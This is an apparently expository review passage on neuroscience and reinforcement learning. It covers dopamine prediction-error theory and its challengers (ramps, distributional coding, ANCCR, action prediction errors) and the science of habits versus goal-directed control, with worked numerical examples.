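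### Ramps on the way to a reward

An animal that knows its way to a reward should have no prediction errors as it approaches. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the last position before the reward is worth 10, the last five positions are worth 6.56, 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. Each value is 0.9 times the next, so the error at every step is zero.

In 2013 Mark Howe and colleagues measured dopamine in the striatum of rats running through a maze to a reward they expected. Dopamine rose steadily until the rats arrived. It rose higher for a larger reward, and in a longer maze the rise was spread over the whole run. This pattern looks more like value than prediction error, and some researchers concluded that dopamine conveys value or motivation.

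Samuel Gershman replied in 2014 that the error can climb too, if the animal's estimates curve upwards more sharply than discounting requires. For example, if the estimates for the five positions are 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, and γ = 0.9, the errors at successive steps are 2.6, 4.1, 5.4 and 6.5. A learner with a separate estimate for each position would soon correct these values. But an animal that computes value from a few features, such as the square of its closeness to the goal, may be unable to represent the right values, so its errors would persist. Gershman's reply shows that ramps are compatible with the theory, though a freely chosen curve could fit almost any ramp.

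In 2020, HyungGoo Kim and colleagues ran a better test. They showed mice a virtual corridor with a reward at the end, and sometimes moved them forward in it without warning. After such a jump, a value signal should rise to a higher level and stay there, while an error signal should spike and then return to the ramp. In the example above, a jump from the position worth 4 to the one worth 16 produces an error of 10.4, and the next ordinary step produces an error of 6.5. Dopamine spiked, and the spikes were larger for longer jumps and for jumps that ended nearer the reward. This is strong evidence that the ramp in this task reflects changes in value.

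Two other findings are harder to explain with a fixed curve. Akash Guru and colleagues reported in 2020 that ramps appeared within a few trials in a new place, faded slowly with long training, and came back when the experimenters swapped a large and a small reward. In 2023 Timothy Krausz and colleagues found that getting or missing a reward just once at a goal changed the whole ramp on the rat's next visit, even if the rat came by another route. One-step learning can't produce this change, because it corrects its estimates only for places the animal has passed through.

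A 2026 model explains both by giving the animal two sources of value. One is the cached value that temporal-difference learning builds up slowly. The other is an inferred value, which the animal works out from how far away the goal is and what it last found there. The inferred value helps to set the target, but the prediction that the learner subtracts is the cached value alone:

$$\delta = r + \gamma\big[k\,V_{\text{inferred}}(s') + (1-k)\,V_{\text{cached}}(s')\big] - V_{\text{cached}}(s)$$

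Here $k$ is the weight given to the inferred value. Early in training, the cached values are close to zero while the inferred values are already about right. With $k = 0.5$ and the five true values above, the errors form a ramp of about 3.3, 3.6, 4.1 and 4.5. As the cached values approach the inferred ones, the errors shrink to zero and the ramp fades.

In simulations, cached values became accurate faster under this rule than under ordinary temporal-difference learning. When the inferred value entered both the target and the prediction, learning was slower than without inferred values. The ramp is therefore a side effect of an efficient way to learn. However, the model does not explain how the brain computes the inferred values. It predicts that silencing the path from the frontal cortex to the midbrain dopamine neurons should abolish ramps.

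Joseph Floeder and colleagues reported in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025) that ramps appeared only when the gap between trials was short, both in simple conditioning and in a virtual corridor. In the corridor, mice ran at about the same speed before the reward whether the gap was short or long. Neither Gershman's curve nor the two-system model includes the gap.

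### Differences among dopamine neurons

In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons differ in which rewards they signal as better than expected. They recorded from mice that received one of seven amounts of juice at random. Some neurons fired above their resting rate for fairly small amounts, and others only for large ones. If every neuron carried the same error, they would all fire above their resting rate for the same amounts.

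Dabney and colleagues explained this with distributional reinforcement learning, an AI method in which a learner predicts the whole spread of possible rewards, not only the average. It changes the ordinary rule only slightly, by letting learners differ in how strongly they react to good and bad surprises.

Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 1 or 9. A balanced learner, which corrects equally for positive and negative errors, settles on a prediction of 5. An optimistic learner, which corrects three times as strongly for positive errors, settles on 7, where three times the upward gap of 2 equals the downward gap of 6. A pessimistic learner, which has the opposite bias, settles on 3. A reward of 5 then produces a positive error in the pessimistic learner, a negative error in the optimistic one and none in the balanced one. If the reward were always 5, all three would predict 5, so their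 predictions together distinguish a variable reward from a fixed one with the same average.

As this account predicts, neurons that responded more steeply to positive than to negative errors tended to switch from a drop in firing to a burst at larger reward amounts. But the recordings could not show whether the rest of the brain uses this information. In 2025 Adam Lowet and colleagues looked for it in the striatum, using odours that predicted rewards with different averages and spreads. Activity there reflected both the average and the spread. Removing the dopamine input disorganised the information about spread but left the information about the average intact, which a theory of average value alone would not predict.

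Neurons also differ in how they discount delay, as Campbell and colleagues had suggested. In 2025, Paul Masset and colleagues found a range of discount rates among mouse dopamine neurons, and a neuron's rate in one task was related to its rate in another. The same year, Margarida Sousa and colleagues combined the two kinds of diversity in a model that predicts how much reward will come and when. In these accounts, dopamine neurons do not all broadcast the same number, but each still signals a temporal-difference error by comparing reward with its own prediction.

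Dopamine neurons' responses to movement and position depart further from the simple theory. In 2019 Ben Engelhard and colleagues recorded single dopamine neurons in mice navigating a virtual maze. Some neurons' activity varied with the mouse's position, some with its movements and others with whether it had been rewarded on the previous trial. When the outcome came, the neurons behaved much more alike, and most responded to reward.

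Rachel Lee and colleagues proposed in 2024 that each neuron computes the error for one part of the value. If the total value is a sum of parts based on different features of the situation, such as position or speed, each part has its own temporal-difference error, and these errors add up to the ordinary one. The activity of a neuron whose part depends on position would then vary with position on the way to the reward. This reconciles the theory with such responses, but it also allows a response to almost any feature to count as part of an error.

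Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, found a more specific mismatch. Mice turned a wheel to show whether a striped pattern was on the left or right of a screen. Thirty of the 40 mice learned the task, some by a shortcut. For example, a mouse using the shortcut learned how to respond to a pattern on the right, and made the other choice whenever the right side was empty.

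For these mice, the absence of a pattern on the right was as good a guide to reward as its presence, and they were equally accurate in both cases. A prediction error based on every useful cue should therefore be the same in both cases. But dopamine in the outer part of the dorsal striatum rose only when the pattern appeared on the side the mouse had learned about. On the other trials, the response to reward stayed large, as if the mouse had not predicted it. In the neighbouring inner part, dopamine hardly responded to reward at the start of training, so even adjacent regions do not receive the same signal.

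### Learning without reward

In 1939 Wilfred Brogden showed that animals can learn to connect two events when neither has any value, an effect psychologists call sensory preconditioning. In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone and then sees a light, with no reward. Later the rat sees the light without the tone and then gets food. When the rat then hears the tone alone, it looks for food.

The temporal-difference rule gives the tone no value. In the first phase there is no reward and the light's value is 0, so the error is 0. In the second phase the light gains value, but the tone is absent, so the rule doesn't update the tone's value. Second-order conditioning reverses the two phases, so the light already has value when the tone comes before it.

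In 2017, Melissa Sharpe and colleagues tested whether dopamine contributes to this learning. They first taught rats that cue A led to cue X, then presented A together with a new cue, C, before X. Blocking would normally stop the rats from learning about C, but the researchers briefly stimulated dopamine neurons as X began. After X had led to food, the rats looked for food more when they heard C than after a comparison cue.

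To test whether the stimulation had only made C attractive, the researchers made the food unpleasant by following it with a drug that causes nausea. The rats then responded less to C, so they had learned that C led to the food by way of X. Silencing dopamine neurons at the transition between two neutral cues also prevented ordinary sensory preconditioning. In further experiments in 2020, Sharpe and colleagues found that cues presented before dopamine stimulation became connected with the events that followed but did not gain value of their own.

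Matthew Gardner, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and Gershman had by then proposed, in 2018, that dopamine signals errors about more than value. Their learner keeps a forecast $M_j(s)$ for each feature $j$ of the world, which is how much of that feature it expects to meet after state $s$, with later occurrences counting for less. Each forecast has an error of the familiar form:

$$\delta_j = x_j + \gamma M_j(s') - M_j(s)$$

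$x_j$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. If the feature is reward, the error is the ordinary temporal-difference error. If the feature is a light, the error is 1 the first time the light unexpectedly follows a tone, and the learner then forecasts the light more strongly when it hears the tone. Once the light predicts food, the learner can multiply this forecast by the light's new value to get the tone's value, without experiencing the tone again.

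Stimulation experiments can't show what dopamine does naturally, so recordings were also necessary. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum while rats learned a sensory preconditioning task. Dopamine tracked errors in predicting neutral cues in the first phase and errors in predicting reward in the second. In the final test, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens reflected the value the rats had inferred.

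Dopamine activity seems to reflect the content of a prediction error as well as its size. Dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of similar value, and *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues, 2019) reported that groups of these neurons together signal what was unexpected. This would lessen Schultz and colleagues' concern that a single number cannot distinguish food from water.

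In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented rats with a cue after the reward, reversing the usual order. Silencing dopamine neurons at the transition from reward to cue prevented the rats from learning what they normally learn about the cue. Control tests showed that the cue had not become unpleasant or easy to ignore. They concluded that dopamine acts as a general teaching signal, not a value signal.

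Novelty alone can also produce a dopamine response. Kutlu and colleagues (2022) found that new, neutral stimuli triggered dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice, and that this release shrank as the mice got used to the stimuli. Mice learn more slowly about a stimulus that has become familiar in this way. Raising or lowering the dopamine response while the mice were getting used to a stimulus changed how well they later learned about it.

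A defender of the simple theory can count novelty as a small reward, as Sham Kakade and Peter Dayan suggested in 2002. This could explain why a new tone releases dopamine, but not why the rat looks for food when it hears the tone. Dudhabhate and Costa therefore list learning without reward among the findings for which "reconciliation seems impossible".

### Looking back from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed a more radical alternative. A temporal-difference learner starts from a cue and predicts what will follow, whereas their learner, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), starts from a reward and searches for what came before it. Rewards are rarer than sights and sounds, so ANCCR has less to keep track of.

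The algorithm works in four steps.

1. When a reward arrives, the learner checks its memory for recent cues. Over many rewards, it estimates how often each cue came first.
2. It compares this with chance, meaning how often it would find the cue by looking back from any ordinary moment.
3. It converts the backward association into a forward prediction by Bayes' rule, $P(\text{cue}\rightarrow\text{reward}) = P(\text{cue}\leftarrow\text{reward}) \times P(\text{reward})/P(\text{cue})$.
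4. If the association is strong enough, it treats the cue as a cause of reward. It then begins to look for causes of the cue.

Suppose a bell rings ten times a day and a snack follows one of the rings. Every snack comes after a bell, so the backward association is 1. Snacks are a tenth as common as bells, so the forward prediction is 0.1. If the snacks stop, the forward prediction falls to zero, but the backward association stays at 1 because there are no new snacks to look back from.

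On this account, dopamine marks an event whose causes are worth learning. Food is such an event from the start, and a cue becomes one through learning. In simulations, ANCCR reproduces blocking, over-expectation and the effects of reward size and probability, so the classic experiments do not distinguish it from temporal-difference learning. Jeong and colleagues therefore ran eleven tests on which they thought the two accounts made different predictions. They measured dopamine in the mouse nucleus accumbens, the region where support for the reward prediction error is strongest.

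In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random moments, on average every 12 seconds. The first drops should be the most surprising, so the prediction error should start high and fall slightly as the mice come to expect sugar there. Instead, dopamine rose in every mouse. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so the rise is unlikely to reflect a growing taste for sugar. Dopamine was also higher after a longer wait, whereas the researchers expected a prediction error to be higher when sugar came sooner than usual.

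In the next tests, a tone came three seconds before the sugar. The dopamine response to the tone grew well before the mice began to lick in anticipation, and was at its peak by the time they did. If the error trains the value that controls licking, the dopamine response and the licking should develop together.

The researchers then lengthened the delay permanently to nine seconds. The mice soon learned to wait, but their dopamine response to the tone did not change significantly. Campbell and colleagues estimated a discount factor of 0.53 per second, at which six more seconds should cut the tone's value to about 2% of what it was. Even a discount factor of 0.9 would roughly halve it. Dopamine also did not drop after three seconds, when the sugar used to come. When the sugar stopped altogether, the mice gave up licking at the tone, but the tone still triggered dopamine release.

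Three tests concerned how value spreads back from the reward. Jeong and colleagues found no burst moving gradually from the sugar to the cue, whereas Amo and colleagues had reported one the same year. When one cue led to a second and then to sugar, the responses to both cues grew together at first, although the second should have come to predict reward before the first. When the researchers suppressed dopamine from the second cue until the reward, every mouse still learned the task and developed a dopamine response to the first cue, although no learning took place in their temporal-difference simulation.

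Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the theory only with conventional assumptions about states. Modellers can define states in almost any way, so the theory might fit their results under a different definition.

### Replies and later tests

Both sides could test this by adding rewards between trials. In one of the 2022 tests, sugar still followed every tone, but the mice also received sugar at other times. Dopamine responses to the tone fell faster than when sugar stopped completely. ANCCR explains this because the tone now came before only some of the rewards. Jeong and colleagues wrote that the prediction error should not change, but that holds only if the model leaves out the time between trials.

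If the model includes that time, the extra rewards make waiting valuable. Suppose the tone is worth 1 and the value of waiting rises from 0 to 0.5. The error at the tone then falls from 1 to 0.5, even though the tone predicts sugar as well as before. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) adds that licking in such experiments follows the dopamine response rather than the value of the cue. If so, the weaker licking is also compatible with temporal-difference learning, provided dopamine influences behaviour directly as well as through learning.

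Lechen Qian and colleagues gave some mice extra rewards without warning and gave others extra rewards after a second cue. Either way, the original cue came before a smaller share of all rewards, so a learner that only looks back from rewards to earlier cues should weaken its association between the original cue and reward equally in both groups. The unannounced rewards weakened it more. Qian and colleagues argued that this favours forward prediction, and proposed a temporal-difference network that learns its own states from experience.

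In a related experiment in rats, Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2024, *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*) reached a different conclusion. They found that a model based on learning causal relationships described the dopamine responses better than a standard reinforcement-learning model did.

Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, answered Qian's group by suggesting that mice partly treat two cues for the same reward as one. Every cued reward would then still support a shared association, and the original cue would lose less of its association with reward. They point to signs of this in both groups' data, but it is an addition to ANCCR, which did not predict it.

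They also report a new test, which relies on the fact that animals usually relearn an association quickly after it seems to have disappeared. Mice learned that tones A and B each brought sugar half the time. One group then heard A without sugar until they stopped licking. A second group had the same experience with A, mixed with trials on which B still brought sugar. Both tones then went unrewarded for a time, before each again brought sugar half the time.

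The first group resumed licking to A within a few trials. The second group learned about A as slowly as if it were new, and 40% never learned it. ANCCR explains the difference by the fact that A did not precede any of the rewards that followed B. When the researchers silenced dopamine neurons during those rewards, the mice relearned A quickly.

Some temporal-difference models protect an old memory by assuming that the animal infers a new hidden context when rewards stop. One of these models also predicted the difference between the first two groups. To test this explanation, a third group heard A without sugar for five sessions before receiving sugar after B in later sessions. According to these models, the memory of A should by then have been protected in its own context, but the third group also relearned A slowly. This is good evidence that rewards can weaken an association after the cue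 has gone, though it comes from a preprint by the research group that proposed ANCCR.

In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested how the spacing of rewards affects learning. Mice took 94 trials on average to learn that a tone predicted sugar when trials were a minute apart, and 8.8 when they were ten minutes apart. Both groups therefore needed about an hour and a half, even though the second had about a tenth as many trials. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. Intervals of 30 and 300 seconds also gave a tenfold difference, and learning about shocks followed a similar rule.

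Temporal-difference learning can accommodate this result because its learning rate can be any number. A modeller could make the rate proportional to the time between rewards, but that choice doesn't follow from the theory. In ANCCR, rewards trigger learning, and the learner learns more from each one when they are further apart. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (2024) offers another account without trials, in which learning depends on how much a cue changes the expected rate of reward compared with the average rate in that place. Burke's result is therefore clearer evidence against a fixed learning rate per trial than for ANCCR.

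### Errors about actions

A learner can also be surprised by its own movements. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, studied a dopamine signal for this kind of surprise in the tail (rearmost part) of the striatum. Mice heard a burst of tones and went to a left or right port depending on whether the tones were mostly high or low.

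The action prediction error is the difference between the action the animal takes and how strongly the situation led it to predict that action. In a simple form, if $H(s,a)$ is the learned tendency to take action $a$ in state $s$, then each time the animal takes that action

$$\delta_{\text{action}} = 1 - H(s,a) \qquad\qquad H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta_{\text{action}}$$

With α = 0.5 and a tendency that starts at 0, the error is 1 the first time, then 0.5, then 0.25. Neither formula includes reward, so repeating an action in the same situation strengthens the tendency to take it, even if the action was a mistake.

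Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when mice turned away from the recorded side of the brain. It hardly responded to rewards, or to sounds when the mice were not acting on them. The response shrank as the mice learned, and changes in their speed or angle of turning could not account for this. It was smaller if the mouse had just made the same choice after the same sound. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement produced a larger response, as it should if the mouse could no longer predict its own action. Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected made no significant difference.

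The signal also affects learning. Mice without these dopamine neurons learned the task more slowly and less well. Stimulating dopamine release in the tail of the striatum during a choice made mice more likely to repeat that choice after the same sound, but stimulating it at the outcome did not. Stimulating the ventral striatum had no significant effect at either time.

Greenstreet and colleagues propose that action prediction errors work alongside reward prediction errors, rather than replacing them. In the same task, dopamine in the ventral striatum behaved much as the reward prediction error theory predicts, and their simulations showed that action prediction errors alone are not enough to learn the rewarded choice. In their account, the mouse first uses the reward signal to learn which choice is rewarded, and the action signal then makes that choice stable through repetition. However,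 the task events in their statistical model explained only 5.5% of the variation in dopamine in the tail of the striatum, compared with 31.3% in the ventral striatum.

### The debate in 2026

In May 2026, Dudhabhate and Costa wrote that neuroscience is probably moving to a new paradigm, in which researchers will either significantly improve the temporal-difference theory or abandon it. They see ramps and differences among neurons as reasons to extend the theory, and learning without reward as a reason to look beyond value. They favour the idea of richer prediction errors, but Costa led the 2025 recordings that support it and so is not an outside observer.

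The group that developed ANCCR challenges temporal-difference learning further. Burke and colleagues claim to have disproved the assumption that more pairings in a given time produce more learning, and the 2026 paper on memory erasure says that looking back explains the results on both sides better than forward prediction does. By contrast, the two-system model of ramps and the 2026 paper on licking keep the temporal-difference error and change either the values that enter it or its effect on behaviour.

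Critics complain with some justice that a theory can fit almost any result if researchers can choose its states freely. But ANCCR also needed an extra assumption to fit Qian's experiment. The two sides disagree less about learning from errors than their papers' titles suggest. Jeong and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their framework is compatible with prediction errors in general and uses errors about the rates of events. The two sides mainly disagree about what the brain predicts and whether it learns at each cue or at each reward.

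| Finding | Simple theory predicts | Observed | Defenders' reading | Critics' reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach to an expected reward | No error on the way | Dopamine climbs | Curved or inferred values make the error climb | Dopamine conveys value or motivation, or depends on the spacing of rewards |
| Rewards of varying size | All neurons switch from drop to burst at the same size | Neurons switch at different sizes | Each neuron has its own prediction | No single error is broadcast |
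| Movement and position | All neurons carry the same error | Many neurons follow other features | Each carries part of the error | Dopamine has several functions |
| Neutral cues | No error and no learning | Dopamine responds and supports learning | Novelty may count as reward | Errors concern more than value |
| Random drops of sugar | Response starts high and falls slightly | Response rises | Other assumptions about states might fit | Dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning |
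| Longer delay after a cue | Response to the cue shrinks | No significant change | Other assumptions about states might fit | The cue still counts as a cause of reward |
| Extra rewards between trials | Response to the cue falls if waiting gains value | It falls, more so if the rewards are unannounced | Forward prediction explains both results | Backward learning does too, if cues share an association |
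| More time between rewards | Nothing definite, as the learning rate is free | Ten times the interval, a tenth of the trials | The learning rate can vary | Rewards trigger learning |
| Dopamine in the tail of the striatum | Response to unexpected reward | Response to unpredicted actions | The reward error operates elsewhere | A second, value-free signal also teaches |

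## Habits and goal-directed actions

A *goal-directed action* depends on a belief about its outcome and a present desire for that outcome, as when one of Thorndike's cats claws at the loop in order to open the door. The clawing is a *habit* if the cat does it only because it worked before. A situation triggers a habit, which does not change immediately when its outcome loses its value.

Drummond and Niv (2020), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, contrast Thorndike's view with Tolman's. On Thorndike's view, a rat that presses a lever for food has learned only to press when it sees the lever. On Tolman's view, it has learned that pressing brings food, so it should press less if it stops wanting the food or if the lever stops producing it.

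Reinforcement learning has a similar division. Model-free learning, which includes Q-learning and actor-critic methods, stores values without storing what leads to what. A model-free learner chooses by looking up a *cached value*, a number learned from past experience. Model-based learning stores what leads to what and uses that knowledge to calculate values when it has to choose.

### A lever worth 1

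Suppose a hungry rat presses a lever, a pellet drops into a tray, and the rat goes to the tray and eats. The pellet is worth 1 and γ = 1. After enough training, a model-free learner has a cached value of 1 for pressing the lever and 1 for going to the tray once a pellet has dropped.

The experimenter now gives the rat the same pellets in a different cage and then makes the rat ill, so that a pellet is worth −1. The lever is not in that cage, so the rat cannot press it and the lever's cached value stays the same.

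| Choice | Cached value | Value worked out after the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Press the lever | 1 | 0 |
| Go to the tray and eat the pellet | 1 | −1 |
| Leave the pellet | 0 | 0 |

Back at the lever, the model-free learner still has a stored value of 1 for pressing, so it presses. The model-based learner predicts that pressing will produce a pellet, which would be worth −1 if eaten and 0 if left. Pressing is therefore worth at most 0, and less than that if it takes any effort. The model-based learner stops at once, although it has never pressed the lever and got a bad pellet.

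The experimenter must run the outcome-devaluation test without food, because after many repellent pellets the model-free learner would stop pressing the lever too. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, the first such pellet would lower the value of going to the tray from 1 to 0.8, and the next press would lower the value of pressing the lever from 1 to 0.98.

Leaving out the food creates another problem, because presses that produce nothing also lower the cached value. It falls to 0.9 after one press, 0.81 after two, and below 0.5 after seven, whether or not the rat has come to dislike the pellets. Experimenters therefore compare rats that have come to dislike the pellets with rats that still like them, and count only the difference between the groups as evidence.

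### Adams and Dickinson's rats

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the first clear result of this kind in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever for one type of pellet and received another type free. The experimenters then used illness to teach some rats to dislike the earned pellets and others to dislike the free ones. In the test without food, the first group pressed less than the second. Both groups had been ill after eating pellets they knew from the box, so a general loss of appetite or a dislike of the box can't explain the difference.

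The rats did not stop pressing completely, and Adams and Dickinson suspected that the remaining presses were habits. In 1982 Adams tested whether long training would make the whole action habitual. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation. Rats that had earned 500 would no longer eat the pellets, but they still pressed about as much as rats that liked them.

Long training doesn't always make animals insensitive to a change in the food's value. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported the opposite in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. When insensitivity does appear, practice at pressing the lever may not be the cause. In one experiment in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, long-trained rats became insensitive because they had eaten more of the pellets while hungry, not because they had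 pressed the lever more often.

The schedule of reward also matters. On a ratio schedule, food comes after a certain number of presses, so pressing faster brings more food. On an interval schedule, food comes for the first press after a certain time, so a rat that already presses steadily gains almost nothing by speeding up. Dickinson argued that a rat on an interval schedule therefore rarely experiences any link between how much it presses and how much it eats, and so loses the belief on which goal-directed action depends. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found that goal-directed control on ratio schedules appeared to grow with training.

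### Mazes without food

Tolman had evidence against a purely value-driven account half a century before Adams and Dickinson. In 1930 he and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. One group always found food at the end and gradually made fewer wrong turns. A second group never found food and improved only a little. A third group found none for ten days, then found food on the eleventh. The next day, these rats made about as few wrong turns as those that had always found food.

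Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats had learned the layout of the maze before their behaviour showed it. A one-step temporal-difference learner could not have improved so quickly, since the first reward would change only the value of the last choice. Eligibility traces would carry some value back to the start, but they would strengthen the wrong turns of that run nearly as much as the right ones.

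Cached values could explain why the second group improved at all if leaving the maze was itself a small reward. This explanation doesn't work for another experiment, which Tolman described in 1948. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a Y-shaped maze with food in one arm and water in the other. When the experimenters later made some of them hungry and others thirsty, most went to the appropriate arm. However, rats that explored similar mazes while thirsty often failed to learn where the food was, so animals don't record everything they pass.

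A learner can pick up the layout of a maze from a different kind of error. Let $T(s,a,s')$ be its estimate of the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Each time it makes that move,

$$\delta_{\text{state}} = 1 - T(s,a,s') \qquad\qquad T(s,a,s') \leftarrow T(s,a,s') + \eta\,\delta_{\text{state}}$$

The learner then scales down its estimates for the other possible states so that the probabilities still add up to 1. Neither formula contains reward. Gläscher, Daw and colleagues (2010), in *States versus Rewards*, looked for the state prediction error in people who first learned the structure of a task without rewards, much as Tolman's rats had. Activity in parts of the parietal and frontal cortex tracked this error, while activity in the ventral striatum tracked the reward prediction error.

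### Two systems and a rule for choosing between them

If animals can act on either kind of value, the brain needs a way to choose between them. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed that the brain has a separate system for each kind and follows the one whose estimate is more certain.

The evidence for separate systems came mainly from rats with brain damage. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part of the striatum, still responded to devaluation after long training. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the frontal cortex, did not respond to devaluation even after moderate training. Each kind of damage removed one type of control and left the other working.

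In the model, both systems estimate the value of every action and the variance of that estimate, which measures how wrong it might be. Suppose the model-based system values the lever at 0.9 with a variance of 0.01, and the caching system values it at 0.6 with a variance of 0.03. The animal acts on the estimate of 0.9 because its variance is lower. Variance here measures the animal's ignorance of the lever's value, not the risk in pressing it. A lever that delivers a reward half the time is risky, but an animal that knows this exactly has no uncertainty about its value.

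The caching system uses experience inefficiently, because bootstrapping takes many trials before a reward affects the values of earlier actions. The model-based system applies each experience to all its values immediately, but its calculation is laborious, and Daw, Niv and Dayan assumed that every step of looking ahead adds some error. More training corrects the caching system's errors but not those from looking ahead. Lever pressing should therefore start under model-based control and later shift to the caching system, as Adams's results suggest.

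Two other predictions follow. Going to the tray is one step closer to the food than pressing the lever, so its value takes less calculation and it should stay under model-based control for longer. An animal that has two actions for two different foods gets less experience with each, so its cached values stay uncertain and even a well-practised lever press should remain goal-directed. The simulations reproduced both patterns.

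The rats' behaviour supports the second prediction better than the first. In the experiment on tray visits, the effect of devaluation after long training was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the data from intact rats with data from two groups that had brain damage. Daw, Niv and Dayan built the model to explain patterns they already knew about, and did not try to match the rates of pressing. The simulations treated each attempt as a separate trial, so they don't explain why ratio and interval schedules should differ.

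Daw, Niv and Dayan linked dopamine to the caching system and left open its role in the other system. In later experiments, dopamine helped rats learn associations between neutral cues, which makes it harder to argue that dopamine serves only the caching system.

### The two-step task

Devaluation gives one measurement per animal, because the outcome loses its value only once. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that tests for both kinds of learning on every trial.

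Seventeen adults each played 201 rounds. They first chose between two Tibetan characters, here called A and B. A usually led to a pink pair of options and B to a blue pair, but on 30% of rounds the choice led to the other pair. The player then chose an option from that pair and either won money or did not. The chance of winning from each of the four options drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so players always had something new to learn.

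The informative rounds are those with a rare transition. Suppose every value starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5. A player chooses A, lands unexpectedly on the blue pair, picks an option and wins.

- A simple model-free learner credits the action that preceded the win. The value of A rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while B stays at 0.5, so the learner becomes more likely to choose A again.
- A model-based learner raises the value of the winning blue option to 0.75 and works out how to get back to it. A is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575, and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675. The learner becomes more likely to choose B.

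| Previous round | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transition, win | Repeats | Repeats |
| Rare transition, win | Repeats | Switches |
| Usual transition, no win | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, no win | Switches | Repeats |

The players used both methods. They were more likely to repeat a first choice after a win, as a model-free learner would be, but the effect of winning also depended on whether the transition had been usual or rare. When the researchers fitted a mixture of the two methods to each player's choices, the median weight was 61% model-free and 39% model-based. However, only seven of the 17 players clearly showed both effects.

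In the brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum followed a blend of model-free and model-based prediction errors, and the model-based share was larger in people whose choices were more model-based. This did not fit the idea of two separate systems with the ventral striatum in the model-free one, because its activity should then have followed only the model-free error. Daw and colleagues suggested that a model-based critic might train a model-free actor, so that the actor stores the results of planning and can use them later without planning again. Brain scans can't separate dopamine from other influences on the striatum, so the blend may not be in the dopamine signal.

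Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare challenged the behavioural result in 2020. They gave players fuller instructions, including a story in which magic carpets usually fly to one of two mountains but the wind sometimes carries them to the other. Players who had the rare transitions explained this way made mostly model-based choices, with little or no sign of simple model-free learning. Feher da Silva and Hare also simulated purely model-based learners with mistaken ideas about the task. Some simulated learners produced the same mixed pattern as the 2011 players, and the researchers found evidence that many real players misunderstand the task.

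This makes the 61% figure considerably less reliable. A player who repeats A after a rare transition that led to a reward may be using a cached value or planning with a wrong idea of how the game works, and the standard analysis treats both as model-free. The 2011 players had practised and knew that each character was linked mainly to one pair, but they may still have had other mistaken beliefs.

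### Can long training give people habits?

If cached values take over with practice, people should also become insensitive to devaluation after long training. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported this effect in 2009. Volunteers pressed buttons for snacks on either one day or three days, then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Those with three days of training kept pressing for that snack.

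Other researchers have struggled to repeat this. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failed attempts to produce habits by overtraining people, using several tasks and amounts of practice. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, also found no sign of habit using a different test, the contingency test, in which the reward stays as good as before but the response now prevents it.

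These failures mean that the evidence for generalizing from overtrained rats to people is weak. They don't show that people have no habits, since a few days of button-pressing is little practice compared with years of driving the same route, and volunteers who know they are in an experiment may pay closer attention to what they do.

*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports more success outside the laboratory. People played a game on their phones in daily life, and longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. Two findings don't fit the standard account. The most engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, despite more practice and more rewards. In an exploratory analysis, people who relied more on model-free learning were more goal-directed.

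Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig argued in 2019 that habits need not involve cached values. In their model, taking an action in a situation strengthens the tendency to take it there again, whatever the result. The rule is of the same kind as the one for learning from action prediction errors in the tail of the striatum. If this tendency starts at 0 and moves 1% of the remaining distance towards 1 with each press, it reaches 0.63 after 100 presses and 0.99 after 500, the two amounts of training that Adams compared. A separate goal-directed system uses reward to choose actions, and it has more influence when outcomes depend closely on what the animal does. That would explain why ratio schedules delay the formation of habits.

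Players in the 2011 two-step task tended to repeat their first choice regardless of reward, as Miller's model predicts. However, a tendency to repeat can't explain how an animal finds a good action in the first place, so reward must also influence choice. In Miller's model it does so through planning, and model-free values would then play little role in habits. A rat's insensitivity to devaluation is therefore evidence of a habit, but not of a cached value.

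### Automatic evaluations can be model-based

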